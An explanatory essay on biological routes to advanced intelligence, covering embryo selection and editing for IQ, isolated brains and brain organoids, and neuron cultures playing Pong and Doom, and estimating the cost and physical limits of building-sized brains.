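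polygenic score = (effect of variant 1 × copies carried) + (effect of variant 2 × copies carried) + …

A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. The score is a statistical prediction and doesn't require anyone to know what the variants do in the brain.

These predictions are still weak. In 2018, Savage and colleagues used data on about 270,000 people to build a genetic score that explained about 5 percent of the variation in intelligence. A year later, Allegrini and colleagues combined several scores and explained up to 11 percent in British teenagers. Companies that sell embryo tests claim to do better. Most of the people in the data had European ancestry, and the scores work less well for people of other ancestries.

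Family circumstances also account for part of these scores' accuracy. Parents who carry variants associated with more education tend to have more money and more books at home, so a score can predict a child's success without the child's own genes causing it. Comparing siblings removes much of this effect, since they grow up in the same home. In such comparisons, the measured genetic effects on years of education shrink by about half, while those on intelligence shrink less.

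### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is:

gain = *i* × *r* × *σ* ÷ √2

Here *i* is the selection intensity, which depends on the number of embryos. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so *i* is 1.54 for ten embryos. The score's correlation with the trait is *r*, and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The √2 is there because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of the population, and halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2.

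A score that explains 10 percent of the variation has a correlation of √0.10, or 0.32:

1.54 × 0.32 × 15 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 5.2 IQ points

With the 2018 score, the gain is about 3.7 points. A score that explained 16 percent would raise it to 6.5. Most couples would gain less than the formula implies, because few have ten healthy embryos and the best one may not lead to a birth. With five embryos instead of ten, a gain of 5.2 points falls to 3.9. These gains are also averages, and siblings typically differ by about 12 points, so the child from the top-scoring embryo often wouldn't be the cleverest of the ten.

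Shulman and Bostrom published much higher estimates in 2014, in a paper on embryo selection. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This requires a correlation of 0.71, which means a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, several times as much as the published scores do. The table compares their estimates with the gains from a score that explains 10 percent:

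| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom | Score explaining 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 10.9 points |

More accurate genetic scores would help more than additional embryos. Selecting the best of 1,000 embryos instead of the best of ten only doubles the gain, because each further improvement requires a rarer combination of genes.

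Repeated selection could achieve more. A laboratory would pick the best embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and select again from the resulting embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of up to 65 points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and up to 130 after ten rounds. The embryos would not have to grow into adults between rounds, so a generation might take months instead of decades. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but this is much harder in humans. Errors in the score would also build up, since each round would rely on predictions for embryos less and less like the people in the original data.

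### Hsu's extrapolation

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, has argued that the limit is far higher still. A simplified version of his calculation treats each variant as a coin toss:

1. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by the same small amount *a*. A person gets either the favourable version (+*a*) or the unfavourable one (−*a*), with equal chances.
2. The total then varies from person to person with a standard deviation of *a* × √10,000, or 100*a*.
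3. Someone with every favourable version would be 10,000*a* above the average, which is 100 standard deviations.

If genes account for half the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, and 100 of them would add more than 1,000 points.

By this calculation, no one has come close to having all 10,000 favourable versions. A typical person has about 5,000. Someone four standard deviations above average, about one person in 30,000, has only about 5,200.

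Hsu points to animal breeding as evidence that selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. A 2005 breed of meat chicken grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age and on the same feed.

An IQ of 1,000 can't be taken literally, because IQ ranks people against one another and there is nobody to compare such a person with. The more important question is how far genetic changes could raise intelligence before the calculation behind that figure stops being accurate.

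**Effects may stop adding up.** Researchers measure the variants' effects in people who have roughly average numbers of them, so the data don't show what would happen in a genome with nearly all of them. For example, a 2022 study linked about 12,000 variants to height, and adding up their effects in the same way would predict a person more than six metres taller than average. No human heart or skeleton could support such a body. Brains also have limits, including their energy supply and the space for wiring.

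**Variants affect several traits.** Some variants associated with higher intelligence also slightly raise the risk of autism or short-sightedness, though others lower the risk of schizophrenia. Small side effects become large when selection is extreme. If two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.2, moving one by ten standard deviations would be expected to move the other by two. Meat chickens, which are bred for rapid growth, often have weak legs and failing hearts. Defenders reply that gene editors could leave out variants with harmful side effects, but they could do this reliably only if someone had measured all of those effects.

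**A variant in a polygenic score may not itself affect intelligence.** People inherit DNA in long blocks, so neighbouring variants are usually inherited together. A study can show that a block affects intelligence without showing which of its dozens of variants is responsible. This hardly matters when choosing among embryos, because each embryo inherits the whole block, but it is a serious problem for editing, because changing the wrong variant would have no effect on intelligence.

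Hsu's coin tosses also give a rough estimate of how many edits are needed. Switching a variant from unfavourable to favourable adds 2*a*, so 50 correct switches add 100*a*, or about 10.6 IQ points. If editors pick the right variant in a block only one time in five, they need about 250 edits for the same gain. Some real variants have larger effects than others, so editors could make fewer edits by starting with those.

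The objections make an IQ of 1,000 very unlikely, but they don't show that human intelligence is already near its maximum. Natural selection balanced intelligence against the size of the birth canal and the energy a large brain needs. Nobody has the data to tell whether a person with every known favourable variant would be far cleverer than anyone who has lived, or too ill to survive.

### How far embryo editing has come

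In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born in 2019. He had tried to disable one gene, *CCR5*, to protect them against HIV. The edits did not match the natural variant he had meant to copy, and not every cell had the same changes. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known.

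He used CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the break. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that human embryos often repaired such cuts badly and could lose a whole chromosome. Newer methods, base editing and prime editing, change individual letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They are safer, but each additional edit adds another chance of changing the wrong place or missing some of the embryo's cells.

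Several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans in 2025 to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited diseases. Many of these diseases come from one faulty gene, so a single correction can be enough. Raising intelligence would require dozens or hundreds of accurate changes in the same embryo. Many countries also forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

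### Twenty years, and then a person

A child born from an edited embryo in 2028 would finish university around 2050. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was also 2050, and most current forecasts are earlier. Clinics can already offer embryo selection, but a child from a selected embryo would take just as long to grow up. These people could contribute to AGI if it takes until the second half of the century, but they would still be at school if it arrives in the 2030s.

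Small gains in IQ from embryo selection could matter if many parents used it. If average IQ in a country rose by five points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.14 to 0.38 percent. Some of those people might find better AI methods, which would help researchers build AGI, although a more intelligent population would not itself be AGI.

Selection and editing produce people, who have rights, get tired, choose their own careers and cannot be copied onto many computers. Santilli's brain in a vat would be closer to a machine, because it could be built for a purpose and connected to instruments. But it would also need brain tissue that could grow, survive and learn without a body, and the animal experiments modified brains only in animals with bodies.

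## Can brain tissue live and compute outside a body?

Biologists have kept whole animal brains alive for hours outside the body or cut off from the body's blood supply, and peppercorn-sized pieces of human brain tissue alive for years. Nobody has kept a large piece of brain tissue working for a long time, which a brain in a vat would require. Small cultures of neurons can do simple computing tasks, such as moving the paddle in a video game, but they rely on conventional software that may do much of the computing.

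### Brains kept alive for hours

In the early 1960s the neurosurgeon Robert White and his colleagues in Cleveland removed the brains of rhesus monkeys and supplied them with blood from a machine or a second monkey. The brains survived for hours, using oxygen and producing electrical waves. In 1970 White joined a monkey's head to another monkey's body. The head could bite and follow objects with its eyes, but it lived only for days.

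The isolated brains of that era probably didn't work normally. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) notes that experiments on monkey and dog brains generally preserved only "markedly suppressed activity". One possible reason is that many pumps produce a steady flow, while a heart pumps in pulses. Without those pulses, blood vessels make less of a chemical that widens them.

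In 2019 researchers at Yale University tried to revive the brains of slaughtered pigs. They removed the brains and connected them to a system called BrainEx four hours after death. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares BrainEx to a heart-lung machine combined with a dialysis machine. For six hours the system pumped a warm blood substitute through the brains in pulses. The fluid carried oxygen on haemoglobin but had no blood cells, and it included drugs to prevent clotting and cell death.

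Much of the cells' ordinary activity came back. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, the blood vessels responded normally again, the neurons used energy, fewer cells died, and a small number of neurons that the researchers tested could still pass signals. But electrodes detected no organised activity across the brain. The fluid contained a drug that dampens neural firing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether organised activity could have returned without the drug.

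A 2024 experiment on minipigs suggests that an isolated brain needs help from other organs. Researchers in China perfused 27 brains outside the body with a fluid based on whole blood, at 37 °C, and added a pig's liver to some of the circuits. The liver helped preserve neurons and electrical activity in the cortex (*Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*). A vat might therefore need a substitute for the liver as well as for the heart, lungs and kidneys.

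Shariff and colleagues came closest to maintaining normal brain activity. They left the brain inside the head of a living, anaesthetised pig but separated the head's circulation from that of the rest of the body. A computer measured the pig's own blood pressure and pulse, then controlled a pump to reproduce them. The researchers did this with two pigs for five hours each. Electrical activity at the surface of the brain and deep inside it stayed at or close to its original values, as did oxygen, pressure and temperature.

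Five hours may not be the limit. Hospital patients have lived for weeks with pumps and oxygenators doing the work of their hearts and lungs. But those patients still have livers, kidneys and bone marrow to clean and renew their blood, and a brain in a vat would not. These pig experiments tested whether brains could survive, but not whether an isolated brain could learn.

### Growing an organoid

The alternative is to grow the tissue from the start, as an organoid. A brain organoid usually begins as skin cells from a volunteer, and biologists make one roughly as follows:

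1. They reprogram the skin cells into stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell.
2. They gather the stem cells into small clumps.
3. They add chemicals that steer the cells towards becoming brain tissue. For tissue like the cortex, these block two signals, BMP and TGFβ.
4. The cells arrange themselves into structures like the tube from which an embryo's brain develops. Stem cells in these structures divide and produce neurons, which connect to one another and begin to fire.

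The largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). But neuron count alone is a poor guide to what an organoid can do. A bee can fly, find flowers and return to its hive because evolution organised its neurons for those tasks and connected them to eyes, wings and muscles. An organoid has no senses or muscles, and its neurons haven't been organised for any task.

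Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has brain organoids that are seven years old, according to The New York Times (2025). Their cells keep maturing, and neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child starting school. But organoids are still poor models of a mature brain, because they mostly reproduce development only up to late in the second trimester of pregnancy (Qian, 2026, *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*). Both findings can be true because individual cells can age even if the tissue never forms the structure of a mature brain.

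### Why organoids stay small

An organoid has no blood supply, so oxygen has to soak in from the surrounding fluid. A larger organoid needs more oxygen, and the oxygen has further to travel. For a ball of tissue, the largest radius at which oxygen still reaches the centre is:

largest radius = √(6 × *D* × *C* ÷ *M*)

*D* is how fast oxygen spreads through tissue, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. *C* is the oxygen concentration at the surface, about 0.2 moles per cubic metre in fluid exposed to air. *M* is how fast the tissue uses oxygen. An adult human brain uses about 0.026 moles per cubic metre each second, which gives a radius of 0.3 millimetres, or a diameter of 0.6 millimetres.

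This rough calculation agrees with experience. *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2026 review, says that lack of oxygen becomes a particular problem in organoids more than 0.4 to 0.6 millimetres across. According to *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration*, organoids can grow to nearly 4 millimetres, but cells inside them die. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* reports that growth usually levels off after several months.

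More oxygen in the fluid would help only a little, because the diameter grows with the square root of the oxygen concentration. Pure oxygen is about five times as concentrated as the oxygen in air, so using it would only slightly more than double the diameter. A real brain avoids the problem with a dense network of tiny blood vessels, which keeps every neuron within a few hundredths of a millimetre of fresh blood.

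### Adding blood vessels

Biologists have tried several ways to feed the centre of an organoid. They can cut it into slices, which lets oxygen in but damages the structure that makes an organoid useful. They can also transplant it into an animal, whose blood vessels then grow into the tissue. Researchers used this method in the mice with a mostly human cortex described earlier, but the tissue then no longer lives outside a body.

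Another method is to add the cells that line blood vessels, or to change some of the organoid's own cells into them. These cells form branching networks inside the tissue. In 2025, *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* reported that these networks reduced cell death in the core. *Vascularised Brain Organoids* (2026) describes organoids grown in chips with tiny channels that carry a constant flow of nutrients past the tissue.

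According to *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury*, nobody had reliably connected the vessels inside an organoid to an outside pump that could push fluid through them. The vessels also form random networks, whereas those in a real brain branch in an orderly way from large arteries to tiny capillaries. Without working circulation, vessels can make an organoid healthier but can't make it much bigger.

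Biologists can get around the size limit by joining several organoids into an "assembloid". In 2025 Sergiu Pașca of Stanford University and his colleagues joined four organoids representing the parts of the nervous system that carry pain signals to the brain. When they exposed the first organoid to the chemical that makes chillies hot, signals passed along the whole chain. Most assembloids join only two to four types of organoid, and each organoid must still absorb oxygen through its own surface.

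### How signals get in and out

To compute with living neurons, researchers grow them on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with a grid of tiny metal contacts. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. An electrode can also deliver a small pulse that makes nearby neurons fire. A game then runs in a loop:

1. Software turns what is happening in the game into pulses, choosing which electrodes to use and how often to pulse them.
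2. The pulses make some neurons fire, and the activity spreads to others through their connections.
3. Electrodes record the resulting spikes, and software counts them in particular areas.
4. Software converts the counts into a move.
5. The game changes, and the loop begins again.

Researchers have been computing with living neurons outside the body for decades. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) traces the field to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which used rat neurons to control robots from around 1999. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated fighter jet.

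Most such experiments use a flat layer of neurons. An organoid has more of the brain's three-dimensional structure, but a flat chip can communicate only with neurons near its surface, as *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* points out.

### Pong in a dish

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) connected flat cultures of neurons to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each chip held about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells.

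Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture. The location of the active electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, indicated its distance. More spikes in one area of the culture moved the paddle up, and more spikes in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same rapid burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball started again in a random direction.

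Neurons in a dish get no obvious reward for winning, so the researchers relied on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the paper. According to this theory, a self-organising system tends to act in ways that make its input more predictable. Since missing the ball led to unpredictable input, the theory implied that the cultures would learn to hit it.

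They did improve. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 in 399 sessions, including several kinds of control:

- chips with nutrient fluid but no cells
- live cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball
- a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle

Only the mouse and human cultures had significantly longer rallies in the later period, when they also outperformed every control. Kidney cells, which don't fire, did not improve.

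The improvement depended on feedback. In another 486 sessions, the researchers gave some cultures the usual feedback after a miss and others no signal. For a third group, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. All three groups received signals about the ball's position, but only those with the usual feedback improved significantly.

This is good evidence that the neurons changed their activity in response to feedback, but they were still very poor players. The human cultures did not have significantly more "long rallies", which the researchers defined as more than three hits in a row, than the empty chips. They also began worse than the empty chips, which made their improvement look larger. The 239 sessions with mouse or human neurons came from only 20 cultures, so there were far fewer independent tests than sessions.

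The biggest limitation of neuron cultures as a route to AGI is memory. Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh each session. The researchers suggest that cortical neurons aren't specialised for long-term memory and that other cell types might do better.

### Cultures against learning programs

In 2025, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs, which are artificial neural networks that learn from rewards by trial and error. When the programs had only as much experience as the cultures got in a session, the cultures did better. They were more sample-efficient, meaning they learned more from the same amount of experience.

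The comparison favours cultures because it limits what computers do best. A program can play thousands of games in the time a culture takes to play a few, save what it has learned, and copy it to other machines. With enough practice, reinforcement learning programs play Pong almost perfectly. The result would matter more if cultures kept their advantage on a harder task where experience is scarce or expensive.

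### The argument over "sentience"

Many neuroscientists objected to how Kagan and colleagues described their work. Kagan's team wrote in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and referred in the conclusion to "intelligent and sentient behavior". They also suggested in the introduction that general intelligence built from living neurons might arrive before AGI. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers challenged the paper's central claim and defended the scientific community's negative reaction to it.

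Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a narrow, technical sense, to mean responding to sensory impressions through internal processes that adapt. They noted that researchers have used at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries. They denied overselling the work, but admitted that their introduction had left out some of the earlier research the critics identified.

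The reply defends the choice of words but doesn't strengthen the evidence. A very simple system could meet the technical definition, so meeting it doesn't suggest that the neurons felt anything or could learn a wide range of tasks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh who wasn't involved in the research, called the experiment robust and interesting. But she said the "simple" circuit responses it showed were no surprise, since neurons in brains adapt in the same way.

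### Recognising speech with an organoid

In 2023 Feng Guo of Indiana University and his colleagues used a brain organoid for speech recognition. Their system, Brainoware, turned recordings of eight people pronouncing vowels into electrical pulses. The organoid responded with a pattern of spikes, which a computer program learned to interpret. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports that the system's accuracy rose from about 51 percent before training to 78 percent, give or take about 5.

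Sources disagree about the task, so it is unclear whether the starting figure of 51 percent was better than chance. The New York Times says the computer had to guess which of two vowels it had heard, which would make 51 percent no better than chance. Other accounts say it had to recognise which of the eight people was speaking, and a guess would then be right only one time in eight.

This method is called reservoir computing. The reservoir is a complicated system that turns each input into a richer pattern. A pond does something similar when a stone is thrown into it, because the ripples contain information about the stone's size and where it landed. A simple program can learn to extract that information from the ripples, even though the pond itself learns nothing. In Brainoware, the program that read the spikes used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each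 measurement by a weight and adds up the results.

An organoid may do more than a pond, because its connections can change. The researchers found that these connections changed during training, so the tissue may have contributed to the improvement. But Brainoware got about one in five vowel recordings wrong, while an ordinary phone can transcribe whole sentences.

### Neurons that play Doom

Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 in 2025. The device keeps neurons alive on an electrode chip and lets customers program how the neurons receive and send signals. Some biocomputing companies also give researchers access to their living neurons over the internet, according to Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*.

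In February 2026 the company posted a video of a CL1 with about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the play as clumsy, with frequent deaths, and Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* says the cells aren't very good at it. Machine-learning programs were already beating Doom's built-in opponents in 2016.

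Doom is much more complicated than Pong, and the system that plays it depends on more software. DOOM Neuron's *PPO training* documentation describes an encoder, which turns the state of the game into electrical pulses for the neurons, and a decoder, which turns their spikes into moves. According to *Neural interface*, the decoder reads 23 electrodes: three for each direction of movement, four for each direction of turning and three for shooting. Both programs can learn, which makes it hard to tell what the neurons contribute.

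The decoder might learn a fixed habit, such as always turning left and shooting, that works reasonably well whatever the neurons do. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who developed the software, warned of a similar problem. He wrote that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it might learn to play the game on its own (Buntz, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, 2026).

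The encoder could cause a less obvious problem by making the decisions itself. If it learns that a pulse near the "turn left" electrodes makes the neurons there fire, it could send that pulse whenever an enemy appears on the left. The game would still stop without the neurons' spikes, but the neurons would only be relaying the encoder's decision, as a copper wire could.

### How to tell what learned

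Cole's software can test whether the decoder ignores the neurons by replacing their spikes with zeros or random numbers, a technique called ablation. If the system plays just as well afterwards, the neurons weren't contributing.

Buntz ran this test on the software alone, without any living neurons. He counted any game scoring above −600 as a success, where the minimum score was −1,000. In 451 games on a data-centre chip, the system succeeded 27 percent of the time with its normal signal, 7 percent with random numbers and 8 percent with zeros. It never killed an enemy in any version, and the results varied a lot between runs.

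Buntz reasonably concludes that the decoder isn't simply playing on its own, since it does worse without a meaningful signal. But none of these games involved living cells, so the software must have produced the whole difference between 27 percent and 7 or 8 percent. A similar difference in an ablation test with real neurons would therefore not show that the neurons had learned.

A convincing experiment would combine several tests:

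1. Replace the neurons with something that responds to pulses but can't learn, such as a simple simulation. If the system improves just as much, the software is doing the learning.
2. Freeze both the encoder and the decoder while the neurons keep playing. Any further improvement must then come from the neurons.
3. Give the neurons meaningless feedback but leave everything else the same. If they are learning from feedback, they should stop improving.
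4. Swap the trained culture for an untrained one. If the neurons have learned something, performance should fall.

The developers say that replacing the spikes of living neurons stopped all learning, and that the system still improved after they froze the encoder. These results are encouraging, but a complete test would freeze the decoder too. By this standard, DishBrain is better evidence than the Doom demonstration, even though its game was much simpler. Its rules for turning spikes into paddle movements were not trained during play, and its researchers tested the effect of changing the feedback.

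### Warnings about "organoid intelligence"

Some of the strongest criticism of biocomputing comes from people who grow brain organoids. In November 2025 Arlotta, Pașca and 15 other scientists called for international oversight of organoid research. Pașca told The New York Times that some start-ups' publicity had gone far beyond their results, and that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous".

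Later that month, researchers discussed the issue at a conference in Asilomar, California. Molteni (2025), in *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, reported that some were worried about a public backlash. Most of them study brain development and disease, work that a backlash could also threaten. A particular concern was the term "organoid intelligence", which Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University use for their research. According to an extract from the article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, two American government agencies, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, have invested millions of dollars in organoid computing.

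Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The New York Times that organoid computers won't match AI on silicon, because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and can't serve as an all-purpose computer. Guo, who built Brainoware, thinks the remaining difficulties are ordinary engineering problems. His group has built phone-sized devices that each hold about six connected organoids, and hopes to reach hundreds.

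Human brains show that neurons can support general intelligence, so Zador's argument is too strong if it means that they can't. It is more convincing about organoids. A human brain gets its abilities from a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and from decades of experience in a body, and organoids so far have neither. Guo is right that no known law of nature forbids a useful organoid computer, but no experiment has yet shown that adding more organoids makes such a computer more capable.

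### What a neuron costs

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 at about $35,000. With the 200,000 neurons used for Doom, that comes to 17.5 cents per neuron:

$35,000 ÷ 200,000 = $0.175

Press reports at the launch gave a figure of 800,000 neurons per device, which would reduce the cost to about 4.4 cents. The table shows what it would cost to buy enough CL1s to match the number of neurons in three brains:

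| Brain | Neurons | Devices, at 200,000 neurons each | Cost | Cost at 800,000 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | 5 | $175,000 | $44,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 350 | $12 million | $3 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 430,000 | $15 billion | $3.8 billion |

A large technology company could afford to spend $15 billion on 430,000 separate dishes, but it would then have to connect, organise and teach them. It would also have to replace the neurons regularly, since Cortical Labs says they last up to six months. For the same money, the company could have bought about 500,000 H100 chips at the 2023 price. Each chip roughly matches Carlsmith's best guess for the computation needed to run a mind.

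Most of the CL1's price probably covers electronics and life support, because neurons are fairly cheap to grow. A larger container could therefore hold many more neurons per dollar if someone found a way to supply them with blood, but it would also need more electronics. The CL1 has 64 electrode channels and reserves five, so its 200,000 neurons share the other 59, or about 3,400 per electrode. At that ratio, a culture with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 25 million electrodes.

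## Could a brain the size of a building work, and would it beat chips?

A building full of human brain tissue would hold as much tissue as about 7.7 million brains and use as much power as a large AI data centre. No known law of physics forbids it, but signals could take half a minute to cross it. Nobody knows how to connect so much tissue to the outside world or teach it anything. Many ordinary-sized brains joined by optical cable would probably work better than one giant brain, and chips would probably still reach AGI first.

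### Ten thousand cubic metres of brain

Santilli gives no dimensions for his building-sized brain. Suppose the building is 30 metres long, 30 metres wide and 11 metres high, which comes to about 10,000 cubic metres, or 10 million litres. A human brain takes up about 1.3 litres and uses about 20 watts:

10,000,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 million brains

7.7 million × 20 watts ≈ 154 megawatts

Multiplying the power this way is reasonable because a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*.

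The same power would run about 220,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 700 watts each. If one H100 matches one brain, as Carlsmith's best guess implies, the tissue would do 35 times as much work as the chips. But if a mind needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of his range, each chip could run 100 minds, and the chips would do about three times as much work as the tissue.

The tissue would run on sugar. Supplying 154 megawatts takes about 850 tonnes of glucose a day, which would cost about $430,000 at 50 cents a kilogram. Electricity supplying the same energy would cost a similar amount, about $370,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

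Delivering the sugar and oxygen would be much harder than paying for them. A human brain receives about three-quarters of a litre of blood a minute, so 7.7 million brains would need about 96,000 litres a second, more than the average flow of the River Thames where it reaches London. That much blood would easily remove the heat, warming by only about 0.4 °C. Blood also cools living brains (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*). But the vessels would have to reach every cubic millimetre of the building, and biologists can't yet build a working circulation for an organoid the size of a peppercorn.

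### Half a minute from wall to wall

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. The fastest axons, which are thick and have an insulating sheath called myelin, carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while thin ones without myelin carry them at about 1 metre per second. A signal would therefore take between 0.3 and 30 seconds to cross 30 metres of tissue, whereas the fastest signals in a human brain cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, according to Hofman. Light in an optical cable covers 30 metres in about 0.15 microseconds, two million times as fast as a signal in the fastest axons.

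Single axons can probably grow this long, since some blue whale axons are thought to exceed 20 metres. Signal delay is a bigger obstacle than length. Suppose a train of thought requires 100 exchanges between two distant parts of the brain. At 5 milliseconds each way, that takes one second. At 0.3 seconds each way, it takes a minute, and with slow axons it takes more than an hour and a half.

A minute might not matter for an engineering problem that takes people months. But distant parts of the building would have to work mostly separately and exchange only their results, as colleagues do. It would be hard for them to work together as closely as the parts of one human brain do.

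### More cells need more wiring

The number of neurons in the building would depend on how its brain was put together. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared brains by grinding the tissue into an even suspension and counting the cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion she would expect of any primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms. Her rule for how size grows is:

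brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.056 in primates

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.55 in rodents

Ten times as many neurons make a primate brain 11 times as large but a rodent brain 35 times as large, because rodents' neurons get bigger as their number increases. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Nobody can check whether these rules hold at the size of a building, but if they did, a brain that large would have 3.3 million times as many neurons as a human brain under the primate rule and 3,900 times as many under the rodent rule.

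Herculano-Houzel suggests that mental ability may rise faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might jump at certain thresholds. This is the most hopeful argument for a giant brain, but the location of the neurons matters too. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. That leaves some 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while humans have about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone.

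Wiring also takes up more of a larger brain. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons, and white matter consists of the long axons that connect distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, reported that white matter grows disproportionately faster than grey matter as brains get larger. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* later found that no single rule fits all mammals. For monkeys, apes and humans, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives:

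white matter ∝ (grey matter)^1.18

The human cortex has about 0.7 litres of white matter, the brain's wiring, for every litre of grey. If the same rule held for the whole building, about 90 percent of the tissue would be wiring, leaving as much grey matter as 1.3 million human brains. The exponent's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.06 to 1.30, so the wiring could take up between 64 and 97 percent of the tissue.

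Hofman used similar trends to estimate the largest useful primate brain. As the brain grows, the cortex and its wiring take up a larger share of it. At about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size, the other regions begin to shrink, and Hofman concludes that processing capacity peaks at around this size. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, those regions would disappear. The building would be more than a million times larger than even this upper limit.

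As Hofman acknowledges, these estimates apply only to a brain that keeps the layout of a primate's. They also rest on a model of processing capacity, since nobody can test a primate with a 3,500-cubic-centimetre brain. An engineered brain could use fewer long connections, but it would then be closer to a group of separate brains than to a single large brain.

### What a vat would remove

In forum comments posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers wrote that energy intake currently limits the intelligence of all mammals, including people. If he is right, a brain with an unlimited supply of glucose could escape the main limit on its abilities.

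Research on apes gives his claim some support. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) argued that apes have limited time to eat each day, and that raw food provides too few calories in that time for both a huge body and a huge number of neurons. They think early humans overcame this limit by cooking. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* questions their model because it used data on ten other primates that mostly eat plants, and left out the extra meat and fat in early humans' diet.

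Both papers are about how much food an animal could find in the wild. Limited food may explain why large brains are rare, but most people today can get more calories than they need, and the extra food does not give them larger brains. Hofman argues that heat and energy would be unlikely to limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size. He expects wiring and slow signals to become a problem much earlier.

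A vat would remove the limits set by food, the skull and the birth canal, but it wouldn't make axons faster or reduce the number of connections between distant neurons. If Hofman is right about which limits come first, unlimited glucose would do little for a single giant brain and would help more with many brains of ordinary size.

### Growing a brain without understanding it

Dettmers rejects engineered brains for a different reason. He argues that people would have to understand the brain at the level of proteins and learn to coordinate those proteins from scratch before they could build one biologically. He doubts they ever will, because the instruments that measure such tiny parts are too large to fit among them. He concludes that efficient biological computation is "not a physically plausible concept".

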